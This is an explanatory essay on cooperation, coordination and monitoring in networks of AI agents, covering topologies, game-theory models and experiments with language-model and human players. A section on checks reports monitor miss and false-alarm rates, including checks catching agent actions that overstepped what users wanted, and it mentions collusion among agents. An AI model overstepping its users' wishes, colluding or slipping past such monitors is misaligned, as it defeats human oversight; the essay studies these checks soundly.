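# Cooperation and monitoring in networks of interacting AI agents

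## Agents, networks and checks explained with a small example

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that works on a task over several steps. It uses tools such as a web browser or a command line, and exchanges messages with people or other agents. When several agents share a task, an orchestrator often divides the work, assigns the parts and combines the results. The orchestrator can be one of the agents or an ordinary program. A link, or channel, carries one agent's output to another. Agents and the links between them form a network.

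Developers link agents because one model can take in only so much text at a time, a limit called its context window. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a way around this limit. A lead agent starts several subagents, each with its own context window, which search in parallel and send back condensed findings. The subagents cannot coordinate with one another. In the company's internal evaluation, this system outperformed a single agent by 90.2%, but it also used about fifteen times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as an ordinary chat. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. So a good part of the gain may come from using more computation, and less from communication between agents.

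According to Anthropic's manual page *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a main agent in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, ordinarily starts subagents, manages all the work and receives their results. Users can also switch on an experimental feature called agent teams, in which the members share a task list and message one another directly. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes sixteen agents that worked on a shared codebase without active human intervention and wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run.

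But a network can fail while every agent in it appears to do its job. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of this problem. It distinguishes failures among agents that have the same goal, failures among agents with different goals, and collusion, where agents cooperate although people need them to compete. In one demonstration, GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, repeatedly rewrote each of 100 news articles in different styles and answered ten factual questions about the article after each rewrite. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Newer models may well lose less, but small losses can add up along a route even when no agent is faulty or hostile. Hammond and colleagues want tools that monitor networks as a whole, and simulations that show which agents and connections most need monitoring.

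### How agents connect

The pattern of links in a network is its topology. In a star, every worker has a single link, to the centre. The star in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) has an orchestrator at the centre, which sends instructions to the specialists and receives their results. The specialists never communicate directly with each other, so one coordinator decides where information goes. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, contrasts this with routing that emerges among peers.

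In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next, as on a production line. For coding tasks, the chain in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* runs from design to coding to review to testing, with no coordinator and no way back to an earlier stage. A tree has a chief agent at the top and further agents below it in levels. *ST-EVO* (2026), a paper on adapting topologies to the task, describes the tree as an arrangement for splitting up tasks. In a mesh, peers deal with one another directly, and in a complete mesh every pair has its own link. A complete mesh of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 links, so nine agents need 36, compared with eight in a star, chain or tree.

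Real networks are often less tidy. In a hub-dominated network, one or a few agents have far more links than average, as in a star, but the other agents may also be linked to each other. *Topology Matters* (2025), a study of how agents leak information from memory, included a star with an added ring linking the outer agents, which gives them shortcuts past the hub. Claude Code's ordinary arrangement can also have shortcuts, since subagents can message each other if the main agent named them when it started them.

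The operator can usually read the topology from the configuration before anything runs. However, *MESA* (2026), a paper on which channels between agents most need protection, points out that the configuration specifies only which communications are possible, while routing and behaviour during the task determine which messages reach the final output. The declared network (the links that the designers configured) may differ from the actual network (the links over which agents influence one another).

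### Cooperation and coordination

Cooperation means bearing a cost so that others benefit, when not doing so would pay the individual more. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that two agents work for different owners, and each can spend effort on testing its code before the other has to use it. Testing costs the agent that does it c = 1 and brings the other a benefit of b = 3. To skip the testing is to defect. The first agent's payoffs are then:

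| First agent's choice | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | b − c = 2 | −c = −1 |
| Defects | b = 3 | 0 |

The first agent gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the second agent does. If the second cooperates, the first gets 3 instead of 2, and if the second defects, the first gets 0 instead of −1. The second agent faces the same payoffs. If both therefore defect, each gets 0, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated. Telling the agents this does not solve the problem, because each would still do better by defecting.

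Coordination means settling on matching choices when all gain from matching. Here the agents have no reason to let each other down. Say that two of them must pick a date format for a shared file, and either format will do:

| First agent's choice | Second agent picks format A | Second agent picks format B |
|---|---|---|
| Format A | 1 | 0 |
| Format B | 0 | 1 |

The second agent's payoffs are the same as the first's. The outcome is stable if both use A or both use B, since neither agent would gain by switching alone. But the agents have no reason to expect one of these outcomes over the other, and if each picks at random, they match only half the time. A single message ("I am using A") solves the problem if the agents can communicate and know that they need to coordinate.

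That proviso matters, as another experiment by Hammond and colleagues shows. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which require drivers to pull right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which drivers pull left. Both copies had the same aim, to clear a path. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. Both conventions were sound, but they were incompatible. The set-up made failure very likely, so the failure rate is no estimate for real traffic. The experiment does show the difference between the two games, because more generous agents would have failed just as often.

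The game that agents in a network face depends largely on who runs the network. A single operator can give all its agents the same goal, and the main problem is then coordination. Agents that act for different owners can also face the prisoner's dilemma.

Coordination is designed when people set it up in advance, with an orchestrator that assigns roles and agents that follow them. It is emergent when it arises from the agents' interactions, as when a convention spreads through a group although nobody chose it. Claude Code's agent teams allow both, since the lead can assign a task to a particular member, or a member that has finished can claim the next free one. Even the emergent version depends on a rule that engineers wrote, a file lock that lets only one agent at a time claim a task, which prevents two members from taking the same one.

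Design does not guarantee success either. Anthropic at first let the lead agent in its research system give short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The engineers responded by requiring an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries for each subagent. Small changes to the lead agent could still alter the subagents' behaviour in ways the engineers did not predict.

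Committed agents, which always promote the same choice, can test how firmly an emergent convention holds. The critical fraction is the smallest share of committed agents that overturns an established convention in at least half of an experiment's runs.

### A network of nine agents

In this example, a company's orchestrator, H, has links to five workers, W1 to W5. W5 also deals with a supplier's agent, X. The supplier has two more agents, Y and Z, and X, Y and Z are all linked to one another. The network has nine links and consists of a star and a small complete mesh, joined by the link between W5 and X.

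An agent's degree is the number of links it has. Each of the nine links has two ends, so the nine agents' degrees add up to 18 and average 2. H has a degree of 5 and is the hub.

Degree says nothing about what lies beyond an agent's immediate neighbours. For that one needs betweenness: the number of pairs of other agents whose shortest route runs through the agent in question. Nine agents form 36 pairs, and in this network each pair has exactly one shortest route, so simple counting suffices. (Where several routes tie for shortest, the usual method divides the pair's count among them.)

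| Agent | Degree | Pairs whose shortest route it carries |
|---|---|---|
| H | 5 | 22 |
| W5 | 2 | 15 |
| X | 3 | 12 |
| Y and Z, each | 2 | 0 |
| W1 to W4, each | 1 | 0 |

H connects the six pairs among W1 to W4 and the 16 pairs made up of one of those workers and one of W5, X, Y and Z, for a total of 22. W5 connects the five agents on the company's side (H and W1 to W4) to the three on the supplier's side, which makes 5 × 3 = 15 pairs. X connects Y and Z to the other six agents, which makes 2 × 6 = 12 pairs.

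W5 has the same degree as Y and Z, which carry nothing for other agents, yet it carries more than two thirds as many pairs as the hub. It also carries more pairs per link than the hub, 7.5 against 4.4. Ranking the agents by degree would put X above W5 and would show no difference between W5 and Y.

Links can be counted the same way, with the pair at the link's own two ends included. The link between H and W5 is on the shortest routes of 20 pairs, and the link between W5 and X is on those of 18. The link between Y and Z is on the shortest route of only one pair, Y and Z themselves. A bridge is a link whose removal would cut the network in two. Both of W5's links are bridges. So are the hub's links to W1, W2, W3 and W4, though removing one of these would cut off only a single worker. No link among X, Y and Z is a bridge, because if one is removed, the two it connected can still reach each other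 through the third. X, Y and Z form a densely connected group, which has many links among its members and few to the rest of the network.

If the two agents on each link play one prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, H plays five games at once and W1 plays one. If every agent cooperates, H earns 10 and W1 earns 2. If H cooperates on every link and its neighbours all defect, H loses 5.

Betweenness measures potential traffic. It assumes that every pair of agents is equally likely to communicate and that messages take the shortest route. If W1 to W4 report to H but have no need to communicate with one another, with W5 or with the supplier, H relays nothing for any of its 22 pairs. Agents can also change messages as they relay them. A finding from W1 passes through H, W5 and X before it reaches Y, and each of the three may shorten it, reword it or leave it out.

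### Checks and their errors

A check is any mechanism that inspects a message or an action and can flag, block or change it. The part of the check that observes and judges is the monitor. Two numbers describe how well a check works: its miss rate, the fraction of dangerous items it lets through, and its false-alarm rate, the fraction of harmless items it stops.

In Claude Code, a model reviews an agent's riskier actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this check had a miss rate of 17% on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped what the user wanted, and a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 ordinary actions. Lowering one rate tends to raise the other. The fast first stage, which errs on the side of blocking, missed only 6.6% but stopped 8.5% of the harmless actions. A slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first has flagged, which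 removes most of the false alarms but also lets more of the dangerous actions through. The 17% is a rough figure, because with only 52 cases, each one shifts the miss rate by about two percentage points.

Even when a check has a low false-alarm rate, most of its alarms can be false. Suppose agents propose 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. At the rates just given, the check stops about eight of the dangerous actions and about forty harmless ones, so about five in six alarms are false.

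A check's miss rate also depends on the cases it is given. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor showed 1,053 paid testers a permission request for a clearly dangerous command in the middle of a coding session. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the automated check stopped 89%. The check's 11% miss rate may not be an improvement on the earlier 17%, because clearly dangerous commands are probably easier to catch than actions that go a little beyond a vague request. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product.

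A shared check is one that serves many agents or several organisations. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026, and that a monitor screened every action before it ran. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions it made that month. That rate doesn't measure how many harmful actions got through (misses) or how many blocked actions were harmless (false alarms). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes a second monitor that reviews the agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person.

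Researchers still disagree about whether cooperation in such networks depends on the pattern of links between agents or on the agents' underlying models and instructions. They also disagree about where checks belong. Checks could be placed on hubs and orchestrators, the most consequential channels, whole groups and their traffic patterns, or the environment that all the agents share, or the agents could check one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for research proposals, *Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Networks of Agents and Emergent Properties*, still lists as a topic for funding which network structures make groups of agents robust and which make them fragile.

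## The view that network structure produces cooperation

In the first of the two views, cooperation comes mainly from the links between agents. Agents with no memory, foresight or goodwill can still end up cooperating if each deals only with a few fixed neighbours and copies whichever neighbour does best. The idea comes from evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when individuals imitate successful others.

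Researchers call the mechanism network reciprocity. Cooperators who are linked to one another exchange benefits, so they earn well and their neighbours copy them. Defectors also earn well next to cooperators, but once those neighbours have copied them, they have no one left to exploit. In a population where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, cooperators and defectors face the same mix of partners, so defectors earn more because they get the same help without giving any.

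The theory assumes that agents copy successful behaviour. AI agents could read one another's results and adopt the approach that worked, or an operator could give weaker agents the instructions of those that perform better. If behaviour in a network never changes in a way like this, the theory doesn't apply to it, whatever its topology.

### Clusters on a grid

The classic demonstration is Nowak and May's *Evolutionary games and spatial chaos* (1992). May later set out its rules for mathematicians in *Necessity and Chance*. Each square of a large board holds a player that either always cooperates or always defects. In every round, each player plays the prisoner's dilemma with its eight neighbours and with itself, which makes sense if a "player" is a group holding a territory. Two cooperators score 1 each, a defector scores T (greater than 1) against a cooperator, and all other outcomes score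 0. Each square then takes the strategy of the highest scorer among its current player and that player's neighbours.

A lone cooperator scores 1, from the game with itself. Each defector around it scores T, so the cooperator disappears in the next round. But in a two-by-two block of cooperators, each scores 4, one point from itself and three from the others. A defector beside the block touches at most two cooperators and so scores at most 2T, which means the block grows as long as T is below 2.

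Blocks of defectors can grow too. A defector at the corner of such a block touches five cooperators and scores 5T, while a cooperator can score at most 9. The corner therefore advances if T is above 1.8. Between 1.8 and 2, both kinds of cluster expand, collide and break up. The pattern never settles, but the share of cooperators stays near 31.8% from almost any starting mix. A textbook chapter, *Spatial chaos in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives the code for a replication with T = 1.85 and 90% cooperators at the start.

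Cooperators are still a minority on this board, and they survive only while the temptation to defect (T) is moderate. The dilemma is also slightly milder than usual, because a cooperator who meets a defector does no worse than if it had defected too. Adding a small reward for mutual defection restores the standard dilemma, and May reports that this makes no qualitative difference. He and Nowak also tried irregular layouts, contests decided partly by chance, and players that update at different times, and cooperators and defectors still coexisted over a broad range of T.

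### The number of neighbours

The grid shows that clusters can protect cooperation, but not how many links an agent can have before the protection fails. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (2006), give an answer. A cooperator pays a cost c for each of its k neighbours, and each of them receives a benefit b. Selection favours cooperation if

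b/c > k.

Here, selection "favours" cooperation if a single cooperator, placed at random in a population with N − 1 defectors, has a greater than 1/N chance of its strategy eventually taking over the whole population. The chance would be exactly 1/N if the game had no effect on who copies whom. In a population of 500 this benchmark is 0.2%, so even a favoured cooperator will usually disappear.

In the model, one random individual dies at each step, and its neighbours compete for the empty place with chances proportional to their fitness. Translated to agents, one agent gives up its strategy and takes over a neighbour's, most likely a successful one's. Suppose a cooperator and a defector compete for the place. Each has k − 1 other neighbours. Write p for the chance that a given neighbour of a cooperator also cooperates, and q for the same chance for a neighbour of a defector. Leaving out what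 both receive from the contested place, which cancels, their payoffs are:

- cooperator: b(k − 1)p − ck
- defector: b(k − 1)q

Since strategies spread to adjacent places, cooperators tend to be next to other cooperators, and p is larger than q. Ohtsuki and colleagues calculate that (k − 1)(p − q) = 1, so the cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour than the defector. The difference between their payoffs is then b − ck, because the extra helper adds b regardless of the number of links, while the cooperator bears the cost c on each of its k links. This difference is positive exactly when b/c exceeds k.

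The derivation assumes that everyone has the same number of neighbours, k, that the population is much larger than k, and that selection is weak, meaning that the game contributes only a small part of an individual's fitness. In simulations with 100 and 500 individuals, the rule fitted grids and similar networks well, but was somewhat less accurate for scale-free networks, in which most members have few links and a few have very many. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) extended the approach to links of unequal strength, provided that each individual's links have the same total strength. An "effective degree" then captures the influence of the structure.

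The result depends even more on how agents revise their strategies:

| How strategies change | When selection favours cooperation |
|---|---|
| A random agent drops its strategy and copies a neighbour, with successful neighbours more likely | b/c > k |
| A random agent keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour, depending on how well each does | b/c > k + 2 |
| A successful agent passes its strategy to a random neighbour | Never |

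The last of these rules removes the cooperator's advantage because the competitors are neighbours. The cooperator has one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector does, but the defector also neighbours its competitor, a cooperator. Both therefore get the same amount of help, but only the cooperator loses payoff by helping. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, found that cooperation fails under this rule for every starting arrangement of cooperators and defectors, provided every individual has the same number of neighbours.

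The nine-agent network, with b/c = 3 and an average degree of 2, would pass the first test but fail the second, which requires b/c to be more than 4, and could not pass the third. Strictly, none of the tests applies, because the network is small and its degrees range from 1 to 5. If every agent were linked to all the others, k would be 8 and cooperation would fail under all three tests. These results suggest that a designer should keep links few, but that advice is of little use without knowing how the agents come to change their behaviour.

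### Why a hub might cooperate

Averages don't show which agents have the most links, and these agents may matter most. Santos and Pacheco, in *Scale-free networks provide a unifying framework for the emergence of cooperation* (2005), simulated the prisoner's dilemma on networks with hubs and found much more cooperation than on networks where every agent has the same number of links. In their model, an agent's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from all its links.

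Suppose that everyone in the nine-agent network cooperates except the orchestrator, H. It collects b = 3 from each of its five workers and earns 15. W1 to W4 each lose c = 1, while W5, which also trades with the supplier's agent X, is left with 1. The workers see that H does far better than they do and copy it, so in the next round all five defect and H earns 0. If H cooperates and its workers follow, it earns 5(b − c) = 10 in every round. Over two rounds, H therefore earns 20 by cooperating, compared with 15 by defecting.

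A cooperating hub can also bring a defecting worker back to cooperation. If only W1 defects, it earns 3, but H still earns 7 (four links at 2 and one at −1). W1 compares its income with that of H, its only neighbour, and returns to cooperation. Workers imitate the hub because its income is high, and the hub keeps that income only if the behaviour they copy is cooperation.

The example also shows a gap in the argument, because H has no cooperating neighbour worth copying once it has ruined its own income. W1 to W4 earn 0, and the only neighbour that earns anything is W5, which gets 3 by defecting on X, so H goes on defecting. Szabó and Fáth, in their review *Evolutionary games on graphs*, conclude that the extra cooperation on scale-free networks comes from hubs that are linked to each other. If H were linked to a second hub with five cooperating workers of its own, H would now earn 3 and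 the second hub would earn 5 × 2 − 1 = 9, so H could copy the second hub and start cooperating again.

But the order of events matters. In the first round, H earned 18 while it was still exploiting its own five workers and the second hub. If the second hub had revised its strategy then, it would have copied H. *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation* (2021) examines small networks with two hubs in which defection is likely to win even though one hub cooperates. On this analysis, the outcome depends on whether the hubs become cooperators, and that depends on the rest of the topology, not just the number of hubs.

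### When the hub's advantage disappears

Hubs dominate in these models because payoffs add up across links. *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* (2014) identifies the very high total payoffs of cooperating hubs as the main reason scale-free networks promote cooperation, and therefore compares the effects of using total and average payoffs. In the nine-agent network, a cooperating H earns 10 in total but only 2 per link, the same as W1. If agents compare averages, H has no advantage over W1. If W1 defects, it earns 3 per link while H's average falls to 1.4, so W1 no longer switches back to cooperation by imitating H.

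*Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks* (2007) varies the payoffs gradually from totals to averages. Cooperators still take over the hubs when payoffs are averages, but they often lose them to defectors. The players with the fewest links also start to influence the hubs, rather than the other way around.

Deducting m from both agents' payoffs for each link between them has a similar effect. A cooperating H then earns 10 − 5m and W1 earns 2 − m. The hub's lead is 8 − 4m, which halves at m = 1 and disappears at m = 2. Orchestrators do face this kind of burden, since they have to read every worker's output with a limited context window.

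AI agents, or the people who configure them, may judge success by totals or by averages, and that determines which is the better model. An orchestrator will look impressive if judged by the number of tasks completed, because all the work passes through it, but it may look no better than a worker if judged by success rate per task. I expect operators to use both measures, so we can't assume the strong version of the hub argument holds.

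Whether cooperation needs network structure also depends on the game. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and both get home if at least one of them shovels. Getting home adds 3 to a driver's payoff, and clearing the snow subtracts 1, split evenly if both shovel. A driver who shovels alone gets 2, two who share the work get 2.5 each, one who sits while the other shovels gets 3, and if nobody shovels both get 0. Each driver therefore does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. In an unstructured population, shovelling and sitting give the same average payoff when 80% shovel, so cooperation survives without network structure.

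Hauert and Doebeli, in *Spatial structure often inhibits the evolution of cooperation in the snowdrift game* (2004), found that a grid can push the share of cooperators below its level in a well-mixed population. The game rewards players for doing the opposite of their neighbours, so clusters of players who act alike are a poor arrangement. Hubs may still help. Santos (2006) compared networks with more and less equal numbers of connections per player and found that inequality favoured cooperation in all the dilemmas studied, including the snowdrift game. Two agents that could each fix the same bug face something closer to a snowdrift game than to a prisoner's dilemma, so tight local clusters could harm cooperation between such agents.

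### Dropping a bad partner

All the models so far keep the links fixed. Agents that can choose their partners can also respond to a defector by leaving. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* (2006), let individuals change their links as well as their strategies. An individual dissatisfied with a defecting partner tries to replace it with one of that partner's neighbours. For example, if W5 defected on X, X could cut the link and connect to H instead.

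The outcome depends on W, which measures how fast links change relative to strategies. Above a critical value of W, cooperators prevail. Close to that value, degrees become most unequal, so hubs arise from the agents' own choices of partner. Rewiring is also needed when individuals have many links each, because Santos and colleagues found that a fixed structure is then not enough to sustain cooperation, even with hubs. This agrees with the rule that b/c must exceed k.

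Rewiring lowers a defector's payoff even if no other agent imitates it. If H defects and its five workers leave for other partners, its payoff falls from 15 to 0. The drop is the same as when the workers copied H, but here they keep cooperating with their new partners. In the nine-agent network, though, W1 to W4 have no other partner, and only the operator could give them one. X could leave W5, but that link is a bridge, so X would need another contact on the company's side. Agents that rewire freely also move the actual network further from the declared one.

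### An experiment with language models

The players in all these models follow simple rules. In some experiments with people and AI agents, structure had little effect, but *NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) reports large effects for networks of language models. Fifty agents play the prisoner's dilemma with each of their neighbours for 20 rounds. Each agent scores 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. Before each choice, an agent receives a description of its own personality, its partner's personality type, their past moves, and the share of its neighbours that cooperated in the previous round.

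The personalities are the 16 types of the Myers-Briggs test, which classifies people as "Thinking" or "Feeling", among other traits. In games between isolated pairs, Feeling types cooperated 76% of the time and Thinking types 22%. The main model was Llama-3.2-3B, with additional runs on small versions of Gemma and Qwen. All three are far weaker than the models that companies now use as agents.

Qiu first compared network structures, measuring cooperation as the share of links on which both agents cooperate. In a regular network, where every agent has four neighbours, the rate was 47.8%. Replacing a tenth of the links with random shortcuts gave 45.6%, and replacing half gave 36.7%. In a scale-free network, it was 42.0%. The regular network also had the highest rate in two repetitions with different random draws, and in larger networks of 100 and 300 agents.

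Qiu's explanation is that shortcuts let defection bypass tight clusters of cooperators, but the regular network had the least clustering of the four. Its clustering coefficient, which measures how often an agent's neighbours are also neighbours of each other, was 0.09, compared with 0.34 for the network with a few shortcuts. The older theories don't predict this ranking either. All four networks have about four links per agent, so the b/c rule gives no reason to expect a difference, and the hub mechanism would put the scale-free network first. The scale-free network did come first with Gemma, but its cooperation rate was only 18%. The regular network and the one with few shortcuts differed by one to two percentage points in each of the three main runs, which is small given that the regular network's own rate ranged from 48% to 65%.

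The better-known result concerns hubs. Qiu took a scale-free network and gave the five agents with the most links, 10% of the population, either a cooperative personality (ESFJ) or a competitive one (ENTJ). The other 45 received random personalities:

| Personality of the five hubs | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 67.5% | 70.4% | 54.8% |
| Random | 43.8% | 56.5% | 49.2% |
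| Competitive | 28.0% | 36.8% | 27.5% |

The paper's headline claim is that the choice of hubs raises cooperation from 28% to 67%. Those figures are for competitive and cooperative hubs, the two extremes, in the first run. Relative to random personalities, cooperative hubs raised cooperation by 24 percentage points in that run, 14 in the second and 6 in the third. Competitive hubs lowered it by 16 to 22 points, an effect that varied less between runs.

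Part of the effect arises because a hub's own behavior counts in each of its links. In the example network of nine agents, H is at one end of five of the nine links. If the other eight agents always cooperate and H switches from defection to cooperation, the share of mutually cooperative links rises from four in nine to all nine, although no other agent has changed its behavior. The same must happen to some degree with Qiu's hubs. To find out how much of the change comes from influence, one could count only the links between agents that are not hubs, or give the same personality to five agents with few links.

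The prompts also contribute to the result. Agents with the cooperative personality are told to value "harmony and cooperation", and neighbours can see a hub's personality type. In a separate test, agents with no personality of their own cooperated more with Feeling types, purely because of the label. A hub's label could therefore raise cooperation among its neighbours before the hub acts.

Removing parts of the prompt gives the best clue to the mechanism. Without the line about what the neighbours did in the last round, cooperation fell to between 23% and 25% in all four networks, and the differences between topologies nearly disappeared. The structure therefore affected these agents through one sentence about their neighbours' behaviour. The effect looks more like conformity. It isn't the mechanism of Nowak and May, or of Santos and Pacheco, because the agents never learned what their neighbours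 earned and couldn't copy the most successful. When Qiu removed both players' personalities from the pair games, cooperation dropped to 7%, which suggests that most of it came from the personalities.

An outsider can also use hubs to steer a network. de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026), in *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, had a language model write persuasion campaigns for 80 simulated agents on a scale-free network. With no limits on the campaigns, the system aimed all ten of them at hubs, and 87% of the agents cooperated. When the campaigns were weaker and could not use fear or misleading claims, 77% did. A formula, rather than a language model, sets each agent's chance of cooperating and raises it with exposure to the campaigns, so the study assumes that persuasion works. Still, it illustrates that a high rate of cooperation can come from pressure on a few central agents.

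### Conventions without a leader

Coordination is easier to explain than cooperation because no agent gains by refusing to agree. The standard model is the naming game, in which agents have to agree on a name for something without anyone in charge. In each round, two agents meet at random, and one, the speaker, uses a name it knows. If the listener also knows that name, both forget all others. If not, the listener learns it.

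Suppose only two names, A and B, are in use. Let x be the fraction of agents that know only A, y the fraction that know only B, and z the fraction that know both. Working through all possible meetings shows that A's lead, the number of A-only agents minus the number of B-only agents, changes on average by

z(x − y)

per meeting. The expression is positive whenever A is ahead and some agents know both names. An agent that knows both is more likely to hear the commoner name next, and it then drops the other. Even if A and B start level, chance soon puts one of them ahead, and from then on the lead tends to grow until everyone uses the same name. No agent needs to know which name is winning, or that there is a population at all.

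*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) tested whether shared conventions emerge among language model agents that interact in pairs. The groups had 24 to 200 agents, based on three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from a fixed list, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they did not. Shared conventions emerged even though the agents remembered only their own last few rounds and their prompts did not mention that they belonged to a group.

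Any agent could meet any other, and repeated random meetings were enough to produce a convention without network structure. The case for structure is therefore weaker for coordination than for cooperation, although the pattern of links can still affect how a convention spreads and how easily committed agents overturn it. Some names won more often than others even when the agents, tested individually, had shown no preference between them. Small tendencies in how the models respond to recent successes and failures can add up over many meetings, and tests of single agents would miss them.

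## The view that the agents matter more than their links

The opposing view is that cooperation depends mainly on each agent's underlying model, instructions and memory, and on the rules it works under. Topology can raise or lower cooperation a little, but it doesn't decide whether agents cooperate at all. Someone who holds this view can accept the mathematics of network reciprocity but dispute whether real agents compare their neighbours' earnings and copy the most successful.

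### An experiment with 1,229 students

Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the theory on 1,229 secondary-school students in Spain. They placed 625 students on a grid, where everyone had four neighbours, and 604 on an irregular network, where students had two to 16. In each round, a student made one choice that applied to all neighbours. Two linked cooperators earned 7 points each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and students earned 0 in every other case. The students received money for their points. Their instructions described the options as colours and never mentioned the prisoner's dilemma.

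Cooperation began at around 60% on both networks, quickly fell to about 40% and then declined slowly to about 30% over 51 rounds. The two curves were nearly identical, although in theory networks with hubs should be especially favourable to cooperation. Students with many neighbours did not clearly cooperate more or less than others, but the network had too few hubs to settle that point.

The students then played another 59 rounds in which their neighbours changed every time. Cooperation was low from the start. It is hard to say how much the changing neighbours contributed to this, because the same students had just spent 51 rounds learning that others often defect.

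The experiment also did not test part of the hub argument. In Santos and Pacheco's model, others copy a cooperating hub because its total payoff is high. The students saw only earnings that the researchers had adjusted for each neighbour's number of neighbours, so that nobody could identify the hubs. The result therefore counts against the idea that hubs help cooperation in general, but not against the narrower claim that they help when agents compare total payoffs.

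### Responding to behaviour instead of earnings

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues attribute the result to conditional cooperation, which means cooperating more when others do. Students who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many of their neighbours had cooperated too. After defecting, they responded little to their neighbours, and if anything cooperated less when more of their neighbours cooperated. The researchers call this pattern "moody". Differences in earnings did not predict what students did next.

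A small calculation shows why topology matters less to such players. Suppose that a player who has just cooperated does so again with probability 0.4 + 0.3x, where x is the share of neighbours that cooperated, and that a player who has just defected cooperates with probability 0.2. (These numbers are only for illustration.) If neighbours are typical of the whole population, the share of cooperators in the next round is

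x(0.4 + 0.3x) + 0.2(1 − x).

Cooperation starts at 60%, falls to 43%, 34% and 30% in the next three rounds, and settles at 28%. The formula doesn't include the number of neighbours, because players respond to the share of neighbours that cooperate. Gracia-Lázaro (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, simulated a mix of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators, and found that network structure neither promoted nor inhibited cooperation compared with a well-mixed population.

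Position can still matter for individual agents. In the nine-agent network, H is the only neighbour of W1. Under the same rule, W1 cooperates 40% of the time if H always cooperates and 25% of the time if H always defects. H's earnings don't affect W1, and having five links gives H no reason to cooperate. But if H is unusually cooperative or uncooperative for some other reason, such as its instructions, this affects four workers who have no other neighbours to dilute the effect.

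Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, had also failed to find an effect of topology. Groups of 24 people played a game in which each person's contributions benefited their neighbours. Average contributions did not differ significantly between networks ranging from separate, fully connected groups to a random network where everyone had the same number of links.

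### When fixed links do help

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, replied that most of these experiments had used payoffs under which the theory predicts cooperation to fail. In the game of Suri and Watts, for example, the effective ratio of benefit to cost (b/c) was 2.67, well below the number of neighbours each player had (k = 5).

Rand and colleagues therefore varied both b/c and k. They arranged people in a ring and linked each person to the nearest one, two or three on either side, so k was 2, 4 or 6. In a laboratory experiment with 109 students, b/c was 6 and k was 2. Over 50 rounds, cooperation stayed high among students with fixed neighbours, but declined when the researchers reshuffled everyone's position each round.

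An online experiment with 1,163 people covered all nine combinations of k = 2, 4, 6 and b/c = 2, 4, 6, with 15 rounds per game. Cooperation levelled off in the second half of the game in the three combinations where b/c exceeded k, and kept falling in the other six. Clusters of cooperators formed only when b/c exceeded k, and in those games defectors did not earn significantly more than cooperators. Reshuffling again led to a decline, even where b/c exceeded k, so high benefits alone were not enough to sustain cooperation.

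The Spanish experiment doesn't fit this explanation so easily. Its payoffs do not divide neatly into a benefit and a cost, but Rand and colleagues give a general equivalent of b/c:

(T + R − P − S) / (T + P − R − S).

T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, and S for cooperating with a defector. With T = 10, R = 7 and P = S = 0, the result is 17/3, or about 5.67. The grid had k = 4 and the irregular network averaged 3.13, so both passed the test, but cooperation still declined.

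Rand and colleagues point out that the Spanish team ran each network only once, and that teenagers may experiment more than adults. This matters because one spontaneous defection can break up a cluster. In the online games where b/c exceeded k, people surrounded by cooperators still switched to defection 5.1% of the time. At that rate, the theory requires b/c to be at least 4.99 for k = 4, instead of just over 4. The Spanish payoffs are slightly above this threshold, but a higher rate of experimenting could have raised the threshold above them. Nobody has shown that this happened, and a single run of each large network is still evidence.

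Even where fixed links helped cooperation, people may not have copied their successful neighbours. If b/c exceeds k, the benefit b from one cooperating neighbour more than covers the cost ck of helping all k neighbours. People who are willing to cooperate as long as they don't lose by it would therefore behave much as the rule predicts, without looking at anyone else's earnings.

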